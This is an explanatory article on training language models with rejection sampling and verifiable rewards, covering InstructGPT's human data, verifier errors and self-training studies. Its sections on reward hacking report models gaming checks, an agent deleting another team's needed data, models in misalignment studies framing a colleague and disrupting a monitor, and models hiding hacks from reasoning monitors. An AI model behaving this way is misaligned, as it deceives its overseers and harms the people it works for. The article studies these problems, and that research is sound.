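# Rejection sampling and verifiable rewards: training language models with less human data

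## How people's work enters the training of a language model

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) are two ways of training a language model on its own attempts at a task. Both need a program that can check the attempts, for instance by comparing a maths answer with the known one or by running code against tests. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps the correct attempts and trains the model to reproduce them. RLVR scores every attempt, and the model learns from the failures too. Some researchers have concluded from the success of these methods that language models no longer need much of the human teaching that earlier models received. That teaching came in several kinds, and whether these researchers are right depends on what it consisted of.

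### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, developers run a very large body of text, most of it from the web, through the network and repeatedly adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to give a higher probability to the tokens that came next. They do this by minimizing the average of −log p(next token | preceding text). Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer at every position is the token that comes next. A model trained only in this way is called a base model.

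Base models have learned a lot but are awkward to use. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a base model that continues the question "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base outputs George W. Bush, then continues with text about an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training a Llama 3.1 model further, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

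Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first step in turning a pretrained model into one that answers questions. It uses the same calculation as pretraining, but on prompts paired with good responses. Developers normally compute the loss only on the response, so that the model learns to answer questions rather than ask them. A response that a person wrote or corrected for this purpose is called a demonstration.

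*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the drawbacks of demonstrations. Good ones are slow and expensive to produce, and there is no single correct response for qualities such as tone, harmlessness or creativity. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to compose an ideal one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes advantage of this.

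RLHF starts with people choosing between responses that the model has produced. Developers use the choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any response r to a prompt a single number. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, ties these numbers to the choices:

```
P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^-(score of A - score of B))
```

Equal scores mean an even chance that a judge picks A, and if A's score is 2 higher, about 88% of judges would pick it. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Only the gaps between scores matter, since adding ten to every score would not change the probabilities.

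After that comes the reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the people whose choices it learned from, and a language model under enough pressure will find responses that score well without being good. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model departs from the version that supervised fine-tuning produced:

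```
reward - β · log( probability under new model / probability under SFT model )
```

A larger β holds the model closer to its starting point.

In one of Liu and colleagues' examples of a preference judgement, someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model's answer is "Jacob Zuma". Another model's answer names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that the information may be out of date and suggests checking. The judge prefers the second answer partly for its accuracy and partly for its manner, but the label does not record how much each counted.

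### InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the classic example of the three stages in sequence. OpenAI reused its training method for ChatGPT, with small differences in data collection. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) gives unusually full counts of the human work.

The InstructGPT team hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test. For supervised fine-tuning, the team had 12,725 training prompts with demonstrations. That number somewhat overstates how much people wrote, because the team built several training examples from one instruction by recombining its sample questions and answers. The demonstrations were also short, averaging 38 tokens on prompts the contractors had written themselves.

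For the reward model, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,207 prompts. Ranking four responses yields 6 pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so the rankings contain between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairwise comparisons. For the reinforcement learning stage, Ouyang and colleagues used 31,144 prompts from customers and no human labels, because the reward model scored the responses in place of the contractors.

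The researchers also wrote the labelling instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one judge, to save money. After training, contractors rated the models' responses to prompts from customers whose data had been kept out of training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the base model it was trained from, 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to the GPT-3 with 175 billion.

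OpenAI had good reason to rely on people's judgement here. About 57% of the requests were for generating text or brainstorming, and no program can check a story about a bear at the beach against a known answer. Classification and question answering, which are easier to score automatically, made up about 18%.

### Seven kinds of human input

InstructGPT's training used every kind of human work that goes into a language model except reference answers. A reference answer is the known correct result, or the set of tests, that a program uses to check a model's attempt. A verifiable reward is a training score that such a program computes, usually 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Verifiable rewards replace some of the human work, but the rest is still needed.

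| Human input | In InstructGPT | With a verifiable reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining text | The text behind GPT-3 | Stays |
| Demonstrations | Responses to 12,725 prompts | Drop out |
| Preference judgements | Rankings on 33,207 prompts | Drop out |
| Problems | Prompts from customers and contractors | Stay |
| Reference answers and tests | None | Become the source of the reward |
| Rubrics and guidelines | Instructions to the contractors | Stay, partly as rules for the checking program |
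| Inspection of results | Contractors' ratings of the finished model | Stays |

A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading an open-ended response, now usually applied by another model. The two entries drop out only for tasks that a program can check, so a developer who also wants the model to write a tactful letter still needs another source of examples or judgements. Unlike the other rows, the row for reference answers shows an added need, because a method that uses fewer demonstrations requires known answers that InstructGPT did not.

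### What "less fine-tuning" can mean

People who expect these methods to reduce fine-tuning may mean fewer demonstrations, less computing or smaller changes to the model. A training run can reduce one of these while increasing another.

Most of the argument about human data is about human demonstrations, but supervised fine-tuning does not have to use them. Lambert describes how the recipes grew from about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people, at the time of InstructGPT to about a million in Tülu 3, most of which came from other models such as GPT-4o. So a developer can give up human demonstrations and still do far more supervised fine-tuning than before. A developer can also do much less supervised fine-tuning and still depend on human demonstrations, if a small set of them turns out to be hard to do without.

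The computing used for reinforcement learning has risen sharply relative to pretraining. Fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the supervised stage and 60 for reinforcement learning, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a thousand trillion operations a second.) Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a lecture from December, compares more recent models by the hours their processors ran. For DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model of January 2025 that made RLVR famous, reinforcement learning took about 5% as many hours as pretraining. For Reflection AI's Beam, of October 2026, it took more than 1.7 times as many, and for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, a month later, about four times as many, though that last ratio rests on an estimate of the number of processors. Hours slightly overstate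 the shift, since reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating attempts, which uses the hardware less fully. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote in a review of 2025, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, that RLVR "gobbled up the compute that was originally intended for pretraining".

How much the weights change is a separate matter. Some fine-tuning methods are designed to keep the change small. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains only small matrices that it adds to them. Developers can use it with either supervised or reinforcement learning. RLVR does not necessarily keep the change small. Lambert notes in the textbook that supervised fine-tuning normally goes through its data once or twice, while RLVR may go through the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times. He adds that many developers of reasoning models have dropped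 the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

### The case for doing without human teaching

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the company DeepSeek, contains the best-known statement of the claim. Its abstract states that pure reinforcement learning can bring out reasoning abilities in a language model, "obviating the need for human-labeled reasoning trajectories", meaning the worked solutions that lead up to answers. DeepSeek's researchers argue that human solutions are costly to collect, and that a model which copies human reasoning is "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars" and will never find better routes that no person would take. They therefore left supervised fine-tuning out of an experimental version, R1-Zero, and rewarded only the final result and its format.

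The abstract's wording covers only worked solutions, which is narrower than its reputation suggests. The reward in the same experiment came from comparing the model's final answers with known correct ones, or from running its code against tests, and nothing in the abstract suggests that those answers and tests took no human work to produce.

David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that the supply of human data good enough to improve a strong model is nearly used up, and that new theorems and technologies are by definition not in it. They also describe "prejudgement", in which a rater scores a proposed experiment or a piece of health advice before anyone has seen the result. A model that learns from such scores cannot get credit for a strategy that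 the rater fails to appreciate, so the rater's understanding limits what the model can learn.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes grounded rewards, which are signals that come from the consequences of an action. A language tutor's reward could be the pupil's exam results, and a system that searches for stronger materials could use measurements of tensile strength from a simulator. The paper's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. AlphaProof started from around a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, generated a hundred million more by trial and error, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

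Silver and Sutton still give people a role in training. By their definition, someone who reports that a cake tasted good supplies a grounded reward, because the report comes after eating it. They also suggest letting users set the goal and say how satisfied they are, so that "a small amount of human data" guides a large amount of learning. They acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning, despite its success at chess and Go, was limited to closed problems with exactly defined rewards. They believe that systems able to act in the world can now get past that limit, because so many things there can be measured.

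Neither work sets out the full argument that supervised fine-tuning and human annotation have become largely unnecessary. Put together from the parts, with the steps it needs to hold, it has five premises:

1. A program can tell right attempts from wrong ones.
2. The model's own attempts, once checked, can replace demonstrations.
3. The checking needs few human answers, or the model can supply the answers itself.
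4. Errors in those answers do little harm.
5. Most of what people want from language models can be checked in this way.

DeepSeek's statement about reasoning trajectories depends only on the first two premises, and only for subjects like mathematics and programming. The third and fourth are needed because reference answers are also human work. If an expert had to solve every problem first, developers would have replaced one kind of annotation with another, and if the model's own answers are used instead, some of them will be wrong. The fifth extends the argument from mathematics and code to everything else people ask of a model, including the stories and brainstorming common in InstructGPT's request log. Someone who accepts the first four but rejects the fifth would expect demonstrations and preference judgements to disappear from training for mathematics and code but continue in the rest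 of training.

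## What a verifiable reward is and how it can be fooled

The argument for training models without human teaching assumes that a program can tell right attempts from wrong ones. The program usually checks something narrower than correctness, such as whether two numbers match or whether code gives the expected output on eight inputs. Training makes the model better at passing the check, so the model can also learn to exploit any gap between the check and the task.

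### The definition

A verifiable reward is a function of a question, a reference answer and an attempt:

```
reward(question, reference answer, attempt) = α   if the attempt passes the check

0   otherwise
```

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named reinforcement learning with this kind of reward RLVR. They set α to 10 after pilot experiments, though 1 is more common. The value matters only relative to β, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the starting model, because doubling both leaves the goal of training unchanged.

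Lambert and colleagues describe RLVR as a simplified form of earlier methods in which models learned from their own reasoning or from running their own code. They kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a checking function, and used RLVR as the last stage in training a general assistant. Their 29,946 prompts consisted of 7,473 grade-school word problems, 7,500 competition problems and 14,973 instructions with checkable constraints.

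RLVR modestly improved the skills it rewarded and did little for the others. In the version with 8 billion weights, the score on word problems rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, on competition problems from 42.0% to 43.7%, and on constrained instructions from 81.1% to 82.4%. The average over all the benchmarks rose from 64.4 to 64.8, and the safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5.

### What each verifier checks

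*Tülu 3* used only answer matching and constraint checks for its verifiable rewards. In *What is RLVR?*, the opening of an online textbook, Kyars now also lists code, proofs, tools and agent environments, but calls writing "extremely unverifiable".

Answer matching is the simplest method. A program extracts the final answer from the response, ignores everything before it, and compares it with the reference answer. To make the extraction reliable, DeepSeek told its model to put the answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box. People have to supply the problem and its answer, and write the rules for when two answers count as the same.

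For code, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests, which run the model's program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. A person supplies either the inputs and expected outputs or a trusted solution that generates the outputs. Passing the tests shows only that the program works on those inputs, which are normally a tiny fraction of the inputs it could receive.

Proof checkers are much stricter. In a formal language such as Lean, the checker confirms that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Nobody has to supply a reference proof, so AlphaProof could learn from a large number of its own proofs. People do have to supply the definitions and a formal statement of the theorem, or check a machine's translation of it. The checker cannot verify that this statement matches what the mathematician intended. If a translation error makes the assumptions contradictory,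 anything follows from them, and the checker will accept a worthless proof.

Constraint checks don't need a right answer to compare against. If an instruction asks for a summary of under 100 words with no commas, a short program can count the words and commas, but a summary that gets every fact wrong can still pass. *Tülu 3* combined ordinary instructions with constraints from a published list and used one checking function for each type of constraint. DeepSeek used similar checks to reward R1-Zero for putting its reasoning between the required markers and, later, to reward R1 for the share of words in its reasoning that were in the intended language. The language reward made the reasoning easier to read but the model slightly worse at its tasks.

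When a model acts through software tools, a program can check the state the model leaves behind. Suppose an assistant for a simulated airline has to move a passenger to a later flight. After the conversation, the program compares the bookings database with the correct final state. The model can reach that state by any route, but people have to build the simulation, write the airline's rules and decide what the final state should be. The program checks only the records they chose to include, so an assistant that changed the booking correctly but told the passenger the wrong departure time would still earn full reward.

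### How it differs from other rewards

A reward model scores a response without a reference answer, relying only on past judgements. In *VerifyBench*, a test of how accurately verifiers judge answers, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) write a reward model as R(q, r), where q is the question and r is the response, and a reference-based reward as R(q, gt, r), where gt is the known answer. A model that grades an essay against a rubric has written criteria to follow, but a neural network still decides whether the essay meets them.

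Some developers take an intermediate approach, giving a language model the reference answer and asking it whether an attempt agrees. Yan and colleagues count this as a reference-based reward and name ByteDance's Seed1.5-Thinking as a model trained this way. The reference answer still determines what is correct, but the judge is again a neural network and may have weaknesses that the model being trained can learn to exploit.

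Process rewards score each step of the reasoning, so they can catch a bad step that happens to lead to a good answer. Judging steps written in ordinary language usually requires another trained network, but a program can check the steps of a formal proof.

DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored outcomes or steps, because such models proved open to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. They also need retraining as the language model changes, which takes computing power and complicates training. DeepSeek had no program that could score helpfulness and safety, so it did use reward models for those qualities when training the finished R1. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second round of reinforcement learning, because longer exposure could lead to hacking. When Lambert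 and colleagues added a reward model's scores to the verifiable reward for word problems, the results got noisier and the language model did worse than with the verifiable reward alone.

### Two ways for a verifier to be wrong

A false rejection is a right attempt that the verifier marks wrong. A false acceptance is a wrong attempt that it marks right. (A mistaken reference answer can cause both at once.)

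False rejections often happen because a right answer is written in an unexpected form. If the reference answer is 0.5, a strict comparison will reject "1/2" and "one half". Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a problem and 40 are right, but 10 of those 40 use a form that the program does not recognize. The pass rate is then 30% instead of 40%, and training treats the 10 good solutions as failures. The model may raise its score to 40% just by learning the preferred notation, without getting better at mathematics.

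Yan and colleagues measured how often this kind of comparison goes wrong. They collected 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response, and had at least two people judge every response. Math-verify, a widely used rule-based program, agreed with the human judgments 67% of the time, while a program that rejected everything would have scored 50%. Math-verify was right on 86% of numerical answers and 76% of algebraic expressions, but on only 55% of multiple-choice answers and 52% of answers in words. It did poorly partly because it was made for mathematics and the test included other kinds of answer.

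Language models that could see the reference answer did much better if they were large enough. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a model with openly available weights, was right 96% of the time, while a Llama model with 1 billion weights was right 44% of the time, worse than chance. On a second set of 1,000 responses, chosen because strong models had disagreed about whether they were correct, gpt-oss-120b fell to 88%. Math-verify scored 76% on that set, not much better than the 71% a judge would get by rejecting every response. So a good neural judge makes fewer mistakes than simple rules do. But the models that wrote these responses had no incentive to fool the judge, and DeepSeek worried about what happens once they do.

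Incorrect code that passes weak tests is a typical false acceptance. A function meant to identify leap years might accept every year divisible by four. It would pass tests on 2019, 2020, 2023 and 2024 but wrongly label 1900 a leap year. A test on 1900 would catch the mistake, but the test writer would have to think of including it.

The damage from false acceptances depends heavily on how hard the problem is. Take a verifier that accepts every right attempt and 10% of wrong ones. On a problem where 10 of 100 attempts are right, it accepts those 10 and 9 of the 90 wrong ones, so 47% of the accepted attempts are wrong. On an easy problem with 90 right attempts it accepts only one wrong one, about 1% of the total. In general,

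```
wrong share of accepted attempts = a(1 - p) / ( a(1 - p) + (1 - r)p )
```

where p is the share of attempts that are really right, a is the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong attempts, and r is the rate at which it rejects right ones. Developers most want to train on problems the model can rarely solve, and those are the problems on which a given verifier is least trustworthy.

Whether a right answer reached by wrong reasoning counts as a false acceptance depends on the purpose of training. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, so answer matching accepts it. This is no error if only the answer matters, but it is a false acceptance if the goal is to teach a method that works on other fractions. DeepSeek's choice to leave R1-Zero's reasoning unconstrained is reasonable when lucky answers are rare, as they are for a problem whose answer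 is a six-digit number. It is riskier for multiple-choice questions with four options, where a guess is right a quarter of the time.

### When training finds the gap

Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task it was meant to measure. It begins with false acceptances, and training can make rare ones common. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts at some hard problems use a shortcut that the verifier always accepts, while genuine attempts succeed 5% of the time. Suppose also that each round trains the model to use the two approaches in the proportions found among its accepted attempts. The shortcut's share rises from 1% to 17% after one round, 80% after two and 99% after three. In practice the genuine attempts would also improve, which would slow this down. A verifier that accepted bad attempts at random would do less harm, because it wouldn't reward any particular bad approach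 more often than another.

Models that have finished training also take shortcuts. At the start of December, Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a public tracker that runs models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked the reward in 0.8% of tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. One agent, told to free space in a build cache shared by several teams, deleted 9,100 MB that another team still needed. A program that measured free space would have counted this as a success. The difference between models suggests that developers can greatly reduce the problem, but testing finished models cannot show which part of their training made the difference.

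The direct remedy is to close the gap with more varied tests and scoring code that the model cannot alter. Another is to limit how far training goes. Lambert and colleagues found that average scores usually dropped as the model moved further from its starting point, even while it received the reward. They therefore compared versions saved during training and kept the one that did best on their development benchmarks. This requires a second measure of quality that is not part of the reward, which someone has to build.

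### Does hacking spread?

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that models that learned to hack the company's own training environments went on to behave badly in unrelated situations. This is more worrying than cheating on coding tests alone. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute with publicly available models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes how both versions worked.

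The researchers first introduced the models to the shortcuts, either by describing them in the prompt or by training the models on invented articles and blog posts about them, some 70,000 in the institute's version. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on programming problems whose checks they had deliberately left open to three known hacks. Finally, they gave the models six tests of misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what their developers want. In one test the model could frame a colleague, and in another it could disrupt a system that monitored it. Anthropic found that the invented documents alone did not make its model misaligned, and that the bad behaviour appeared after the model had learned to hack.

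Golechha and colleagues used four models, two from the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. When the prompt described the hacks and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to use them under most settings of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the documents alone, only the two Olmo models learned to hack.

The evidence that hacking led to wider misalignment is weaker. Among the models that learned from the documents, the average rate of misaligned behaviour over the six tests ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. The highest rate came from a run of the smaller Olmo model that framed the colleague 65% of the time, and that one test accounts for nearly 11 of the 12.8 points. The researchers also trained models in the same way with the hacks disabled, and the smaller Olmo still became slightly more misaligned, so hacking cannot be the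 only cause. The larger Olmo showed a clear increase over its comparison run. But the documents alone had already made it more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, which differs from Anthropic's result. The institute concluded that the models consistently hacked but did not consistently become misaligned.

Imitating successful hacks can have a similar effect. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes experiments with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini in which training on examples of hacking that did little harm raised the rate of successful hacking on seriously harmful tasks from 28% to 78%. All the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which makes it easier for hacking to carry over from one to another. Still, the result matters for any method that trains a model on attempts a verifier has accepted, because some of those attempts may be hacks.

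These results show that a model can learn to exploit a programmed check, as it can a neural reward model, so using a program does not rule out reward hacking. The institute's environments scored the models with tests that ran their code, without a neural reward model. The researchers had left the loopholes in and told the models about them, so the results do not show how often hacking occurs in a carefully built environment. A more limited form of DeepSeek's argument still holds: a fixed program has no learned weak spots, and people can repair a fault once they have found it.

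### Reading the model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and often mention in it that they are about to take a shortcut, which helps developers find hacks. Developers may also want to penalize the model for such thoughts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that did this by accident, when a penalty for shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning. The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

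The run was small and did not produce a released model. During the run, open discussion of shortcuts, which Google measured by counting words related to hacking, fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. Anyone relying on the word count would have seen a large improvement while the cheating got worse. The share of hacks in which the model gave no hint of what it was doing rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. The number of hacks that the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

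In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer act on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is the best evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning it. But reasoning can be misleading even without such a penalty. Golechha and colleagues used none, and some of their models still wrote as though they were solving the problem properly and then submitted a hack. This happened more often when the separate penalty for moving away from the starting model was high, so this standard safeguard against overtraining may make hacks harder to spot.

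People therefore have to inspect the solutions as well as the reasoning, and compare the two. They need to look hardest at the accepted attempts, because a successful hack gets full marks and a rising score doesn't look suspicious. They also have to inspect the training set-up. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview exposed the model's reasoning to the training signal by mistake, and that this was at least the second such accident at Anthropic. A verifier that checks answers cannot catch this kind of error, because the error is in which text the training code sends to be scored.

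## Rejection sampling, or training on the model's own correct answers

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) trains a model on its own attempts that a verifier accepts, using the same calculation as ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Only the source of the responses changes, so if a model's own checked attempts can replace demonstrations, we should see it first in RFT.

### The procedure

A developer needs a set of problems, a way to check answers to them, and a model that already solves some of them.

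1. Sample N attempts at each problem. Published recipes range from 1 to 100. The sampling temperature, which controls how often the model departs from its most probable next token, has to be high enough for the attempts to differ.
2. Run the verifier and discard the failures.
3. Remove duplicates, and often limit how many attempts any one problem may contribute.
4. Fine-tune on what is left.
5. If wanted, sample again from the new model and repeat.

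The loss is the one from supervised fine-tuning, with kept attempts in place of human responses:

```
loss = - average over kept pairs (x, y) of  Σ_t log p( y_t | x, y_1 ... y_(t-1) )
```

Here x is the problem, y is a kept attempt and y_t is its t-th token. Multiplying each attempt's log-probability by its reward, 1 or 0, and averaging over all the attempts gives the same training objective apart from a constant factor. A wrong attempt adds nothing to the sum, so it becomes less likely only because the correct ones take up more of the total probability.

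Developers also make many smaller choices, such as which prompts to use and when to run this stage. Lambert notes in the textbook that these choices are poorly documented in the literature.

### Von Neumann's method and best-of-N

The name comes from a statistical technique that John von Neumann described in 1951. It produces samples from a distribution q when one can only draw from another distribution, p. One draws y from p and accepts it with probability

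```
q(y) / ( M · p(y) )
```

where M is a constant large enough that the fraction never exceeds 1. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that many papers on language models use the name for something different, picking the highest-scoring of n samples.

Keeping every correct attempt fits von Neumann's definition of rejection sampling. Let p be the model's distribution over attempts and q the same distribution restricted to correct ones. For a correct attempt, q(y) is p(y) divided by the pass rate, and for a wrong one it is zero. Setting M to 1 divided by the pass rate makes the acceptance probability 1 for correct attempts and 0 for wrong ones. The procedure no longer fits the definition once a developer removes duplicates or caps the number kept per problem, because this changes the proportions of the kept attempts from the model's own, usually on purpose.

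In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers to a user's question, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. *RewardBench 2* (2025) classes this as a way of using more compute at run time, since the weights stay the same. The model must write N answers to every question, whereas RFT generates its extra samples once, during training.

A verifier that needs a reference answer can't pick among answers to a new question, because nobody has the reference. Best-of-N therefore usually depends on a reward model. Liu and colleagues warn that a larger N raises the chance of finding a response that exploits the reward model's errors.

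### Three problems, 64 attempts each

Suppose a model has pass rates of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.02 on three problems and makes 64 attempts at each. The table gives the expected number of correct attempts kept for each problem, first with no limit and then with a limit of 10 per problem.

| Pass rate | Correct attempts | Share of data | Kept with a cap of 10 | Share with the cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
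| 0.9 | 57.6 | 74% | 10 | 47% |
| 0.3 | 19.2 | 25% | 10 | 47% |
| 0.02 | 1.3 | 1.6% | 1.3 | 6% |

Without a cap on the number of correct answers kept per problem, about three quarters of the training data comes from a problem the model could already solve. The model solves the hardest problem on only 2% of attempts, so the probability of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73%. More than a quarter of the time, the training data contains no answers to that problem.

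The cap makes the mixture more even by discarding about 57 of the 78 correct attempts, but it adds no correct attempts at the hardest problem. A developer would have to sample 500 attempts at that problem to expect ten correct ones. For this reason, *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) criticizes the usual practice of sampling every problem equally often.

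### Hints for problems the model cannot solve

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), an early version of the loop for language models, already had trouble with hard problems. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion weights, and put ten worked examples in its prompt. The model made one attempt at each of 9,741 questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The researchers kept the attempts that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process until the scores levelled off.

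The model never trained on the questions it kept getting wrong, so it stopped improving. The researchers then gave it the correct answer to each failed question and asked for reasoning that led to that answer. They removed the supplied answer from the prompt in the resulting training example, as if the model had found the solution unaided.

Accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them. When trained to give answers without reasoning, GPT-J reached only 60.0%, and a version of GPT-3 about 30 times as large reached 73.0%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, hints added only 0.5% of the training problems and raised accuracy only from 10.1% to 10.7%.

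STaR used very few human demonstrations, but it needed a reference answer for every question and a model capable enough to begin learning from its own correct answers. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not do this even on addition.

### Filtering with a reward model

Meta used the same idea for conversation, where no program can check whether a reply is correct. For the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023), the developers sampled several replies to each prompt, used a reward model to pick the best, and fine-tuned on it. They sampled only from the largest model, which had 70 billion weights, and trained the smaller ones on its replies. Until the fourth of five versions, rejection sampling was their only method for training against the reward model. After that they also used PPO, the standard algorithm for RLHF at the time.

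At first, each version of the model was trained only on samples from the previous version, and by the third version the model had become worse at writing rhymes. Meta says that adding the best samples from all earlier versions fixed this, but gives no figures.

A project can collect fewer demonstrations and still use more human annotation overall, as Llama 2 did. Meta stopped at 27,540 demonstrations, partly because its fine-tuned model's replies were often as good as the annotators'. But it collected 1,418,091 human comparisons for the reward models, or about 51 for every demonstration.

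Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, used a reward model to filter a model's own translations. In a "Grow" step, the model wrote many translations. In several "Improve" steps, the researchers fine-tuned it on the translations that scored above a threshold, which they raised in stages from 0.7 to as high as 0.99 on a scale of 0 to 1. This got more use out of each batch of samples, which take a lot of compute to generate.

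On German-to-English translation, the average reward rose from 70.9 out of 100 after supervised training to 77.8 after one Grow step and 83.1 after two. With best-of-N sampling, the best ReST model needed fewer than 10 samples to match the reward that the supervised model reached with 200.

Human raters also scored the ReST translations above the supervised model's. But their ranking of the ReST versions differed from the reward model's, and they gave the best scores after a single Grow step, even though the reward kept rising with more Grow steps.

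### Variety matters more than volume

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) returned to exact checking in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, using GSM8K. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on human-written solutions to the 7,473 training questions, then sampled 100 attempts per question from each model. They removed attempts with wrong answers or faulty calculations, and kept one attempt for each distinct list of equations. They then fine-tuned the pretrained models on the human solutions and the remaining attempts together.

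The 7-billion-weight LLaMA produced 53.3 correct attempts per question on average, but only 5.25 distinct ones. Training on the distinct ones raised its test accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%. Keeping the duplicates gave similar accuracy but took much longer, which suggests that the other 48 attempts per question added little. Going from 25 to 100 attempts per question raised the number of distinct solutions only from 2.93 to 5.25.

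The 33-billion-weight model averaged 88.7 correct attempts per question but only 2.78 distinct solutions, and its accuracy did not improve (54.6% before RFT, 54.5% after). Yuan and colleagues think it had largely memorized the human solutions. A high pass rate on the training problems can therefore be a bad sign for RFT, because the model may generate few new solutions to train on.

Pooling samples from several models worked better, bringing the 7-billion-weight model to 49.3% and the 33-billion-weight model to 57.9%. But the smaller model was learning partly from models almost twice its size, so this was no longer pure self-improvement. Some researchers drop self-improvement altogether. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) defines rejection fine-tuning with a teacher model such as GPT-4 writing the attempts, though the filter still needs the reference answers.

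The computing cost was tiny. Sampling from the 7-billion-weight model took about 10 processor-hours, against 82,000 for its pretraining.

### Against human-written solutions

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, is the best test of whether a model's own attempts can replace human demonstrations. The team trained PaLM 2 models on 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 2,342 introductory programming problems. In each round, their method, ReST-EM, samples 32 attempts per mathematics problem or 64 per programming problem, keeps at most 10 correct attempts for each problem, and fine-tunes the original pretrained model on them. Human solutions appeared only as a few examples in the prompt.

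Models trained on these attempts did better in both subjects than models trained on the human solutions. That comparison favoured the model's attempts, since a problem could have ten of them but usually only one human solution. The researchers therefore took about 5,000 mathematics problems that the model had solved at least once, and compared training on one human solution per problem with training on one randomly chosen model solution per problem. The model's solutions still gave better results.

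This is strong evidence for the second premise of the case against human teaching, but only for problems that the model can sometimes solve. The one-to-one comparison left out the other 2,500 or so problems, where the model might have learned most from a human solution.

Singh and colleagues suggest that the model's own solutions work better because they are closer to what it would write. Their results don't settle whether this explanation is right. A smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from a larger model's solutions than from its own, but the larger model had also solved more problems and came from the same family.

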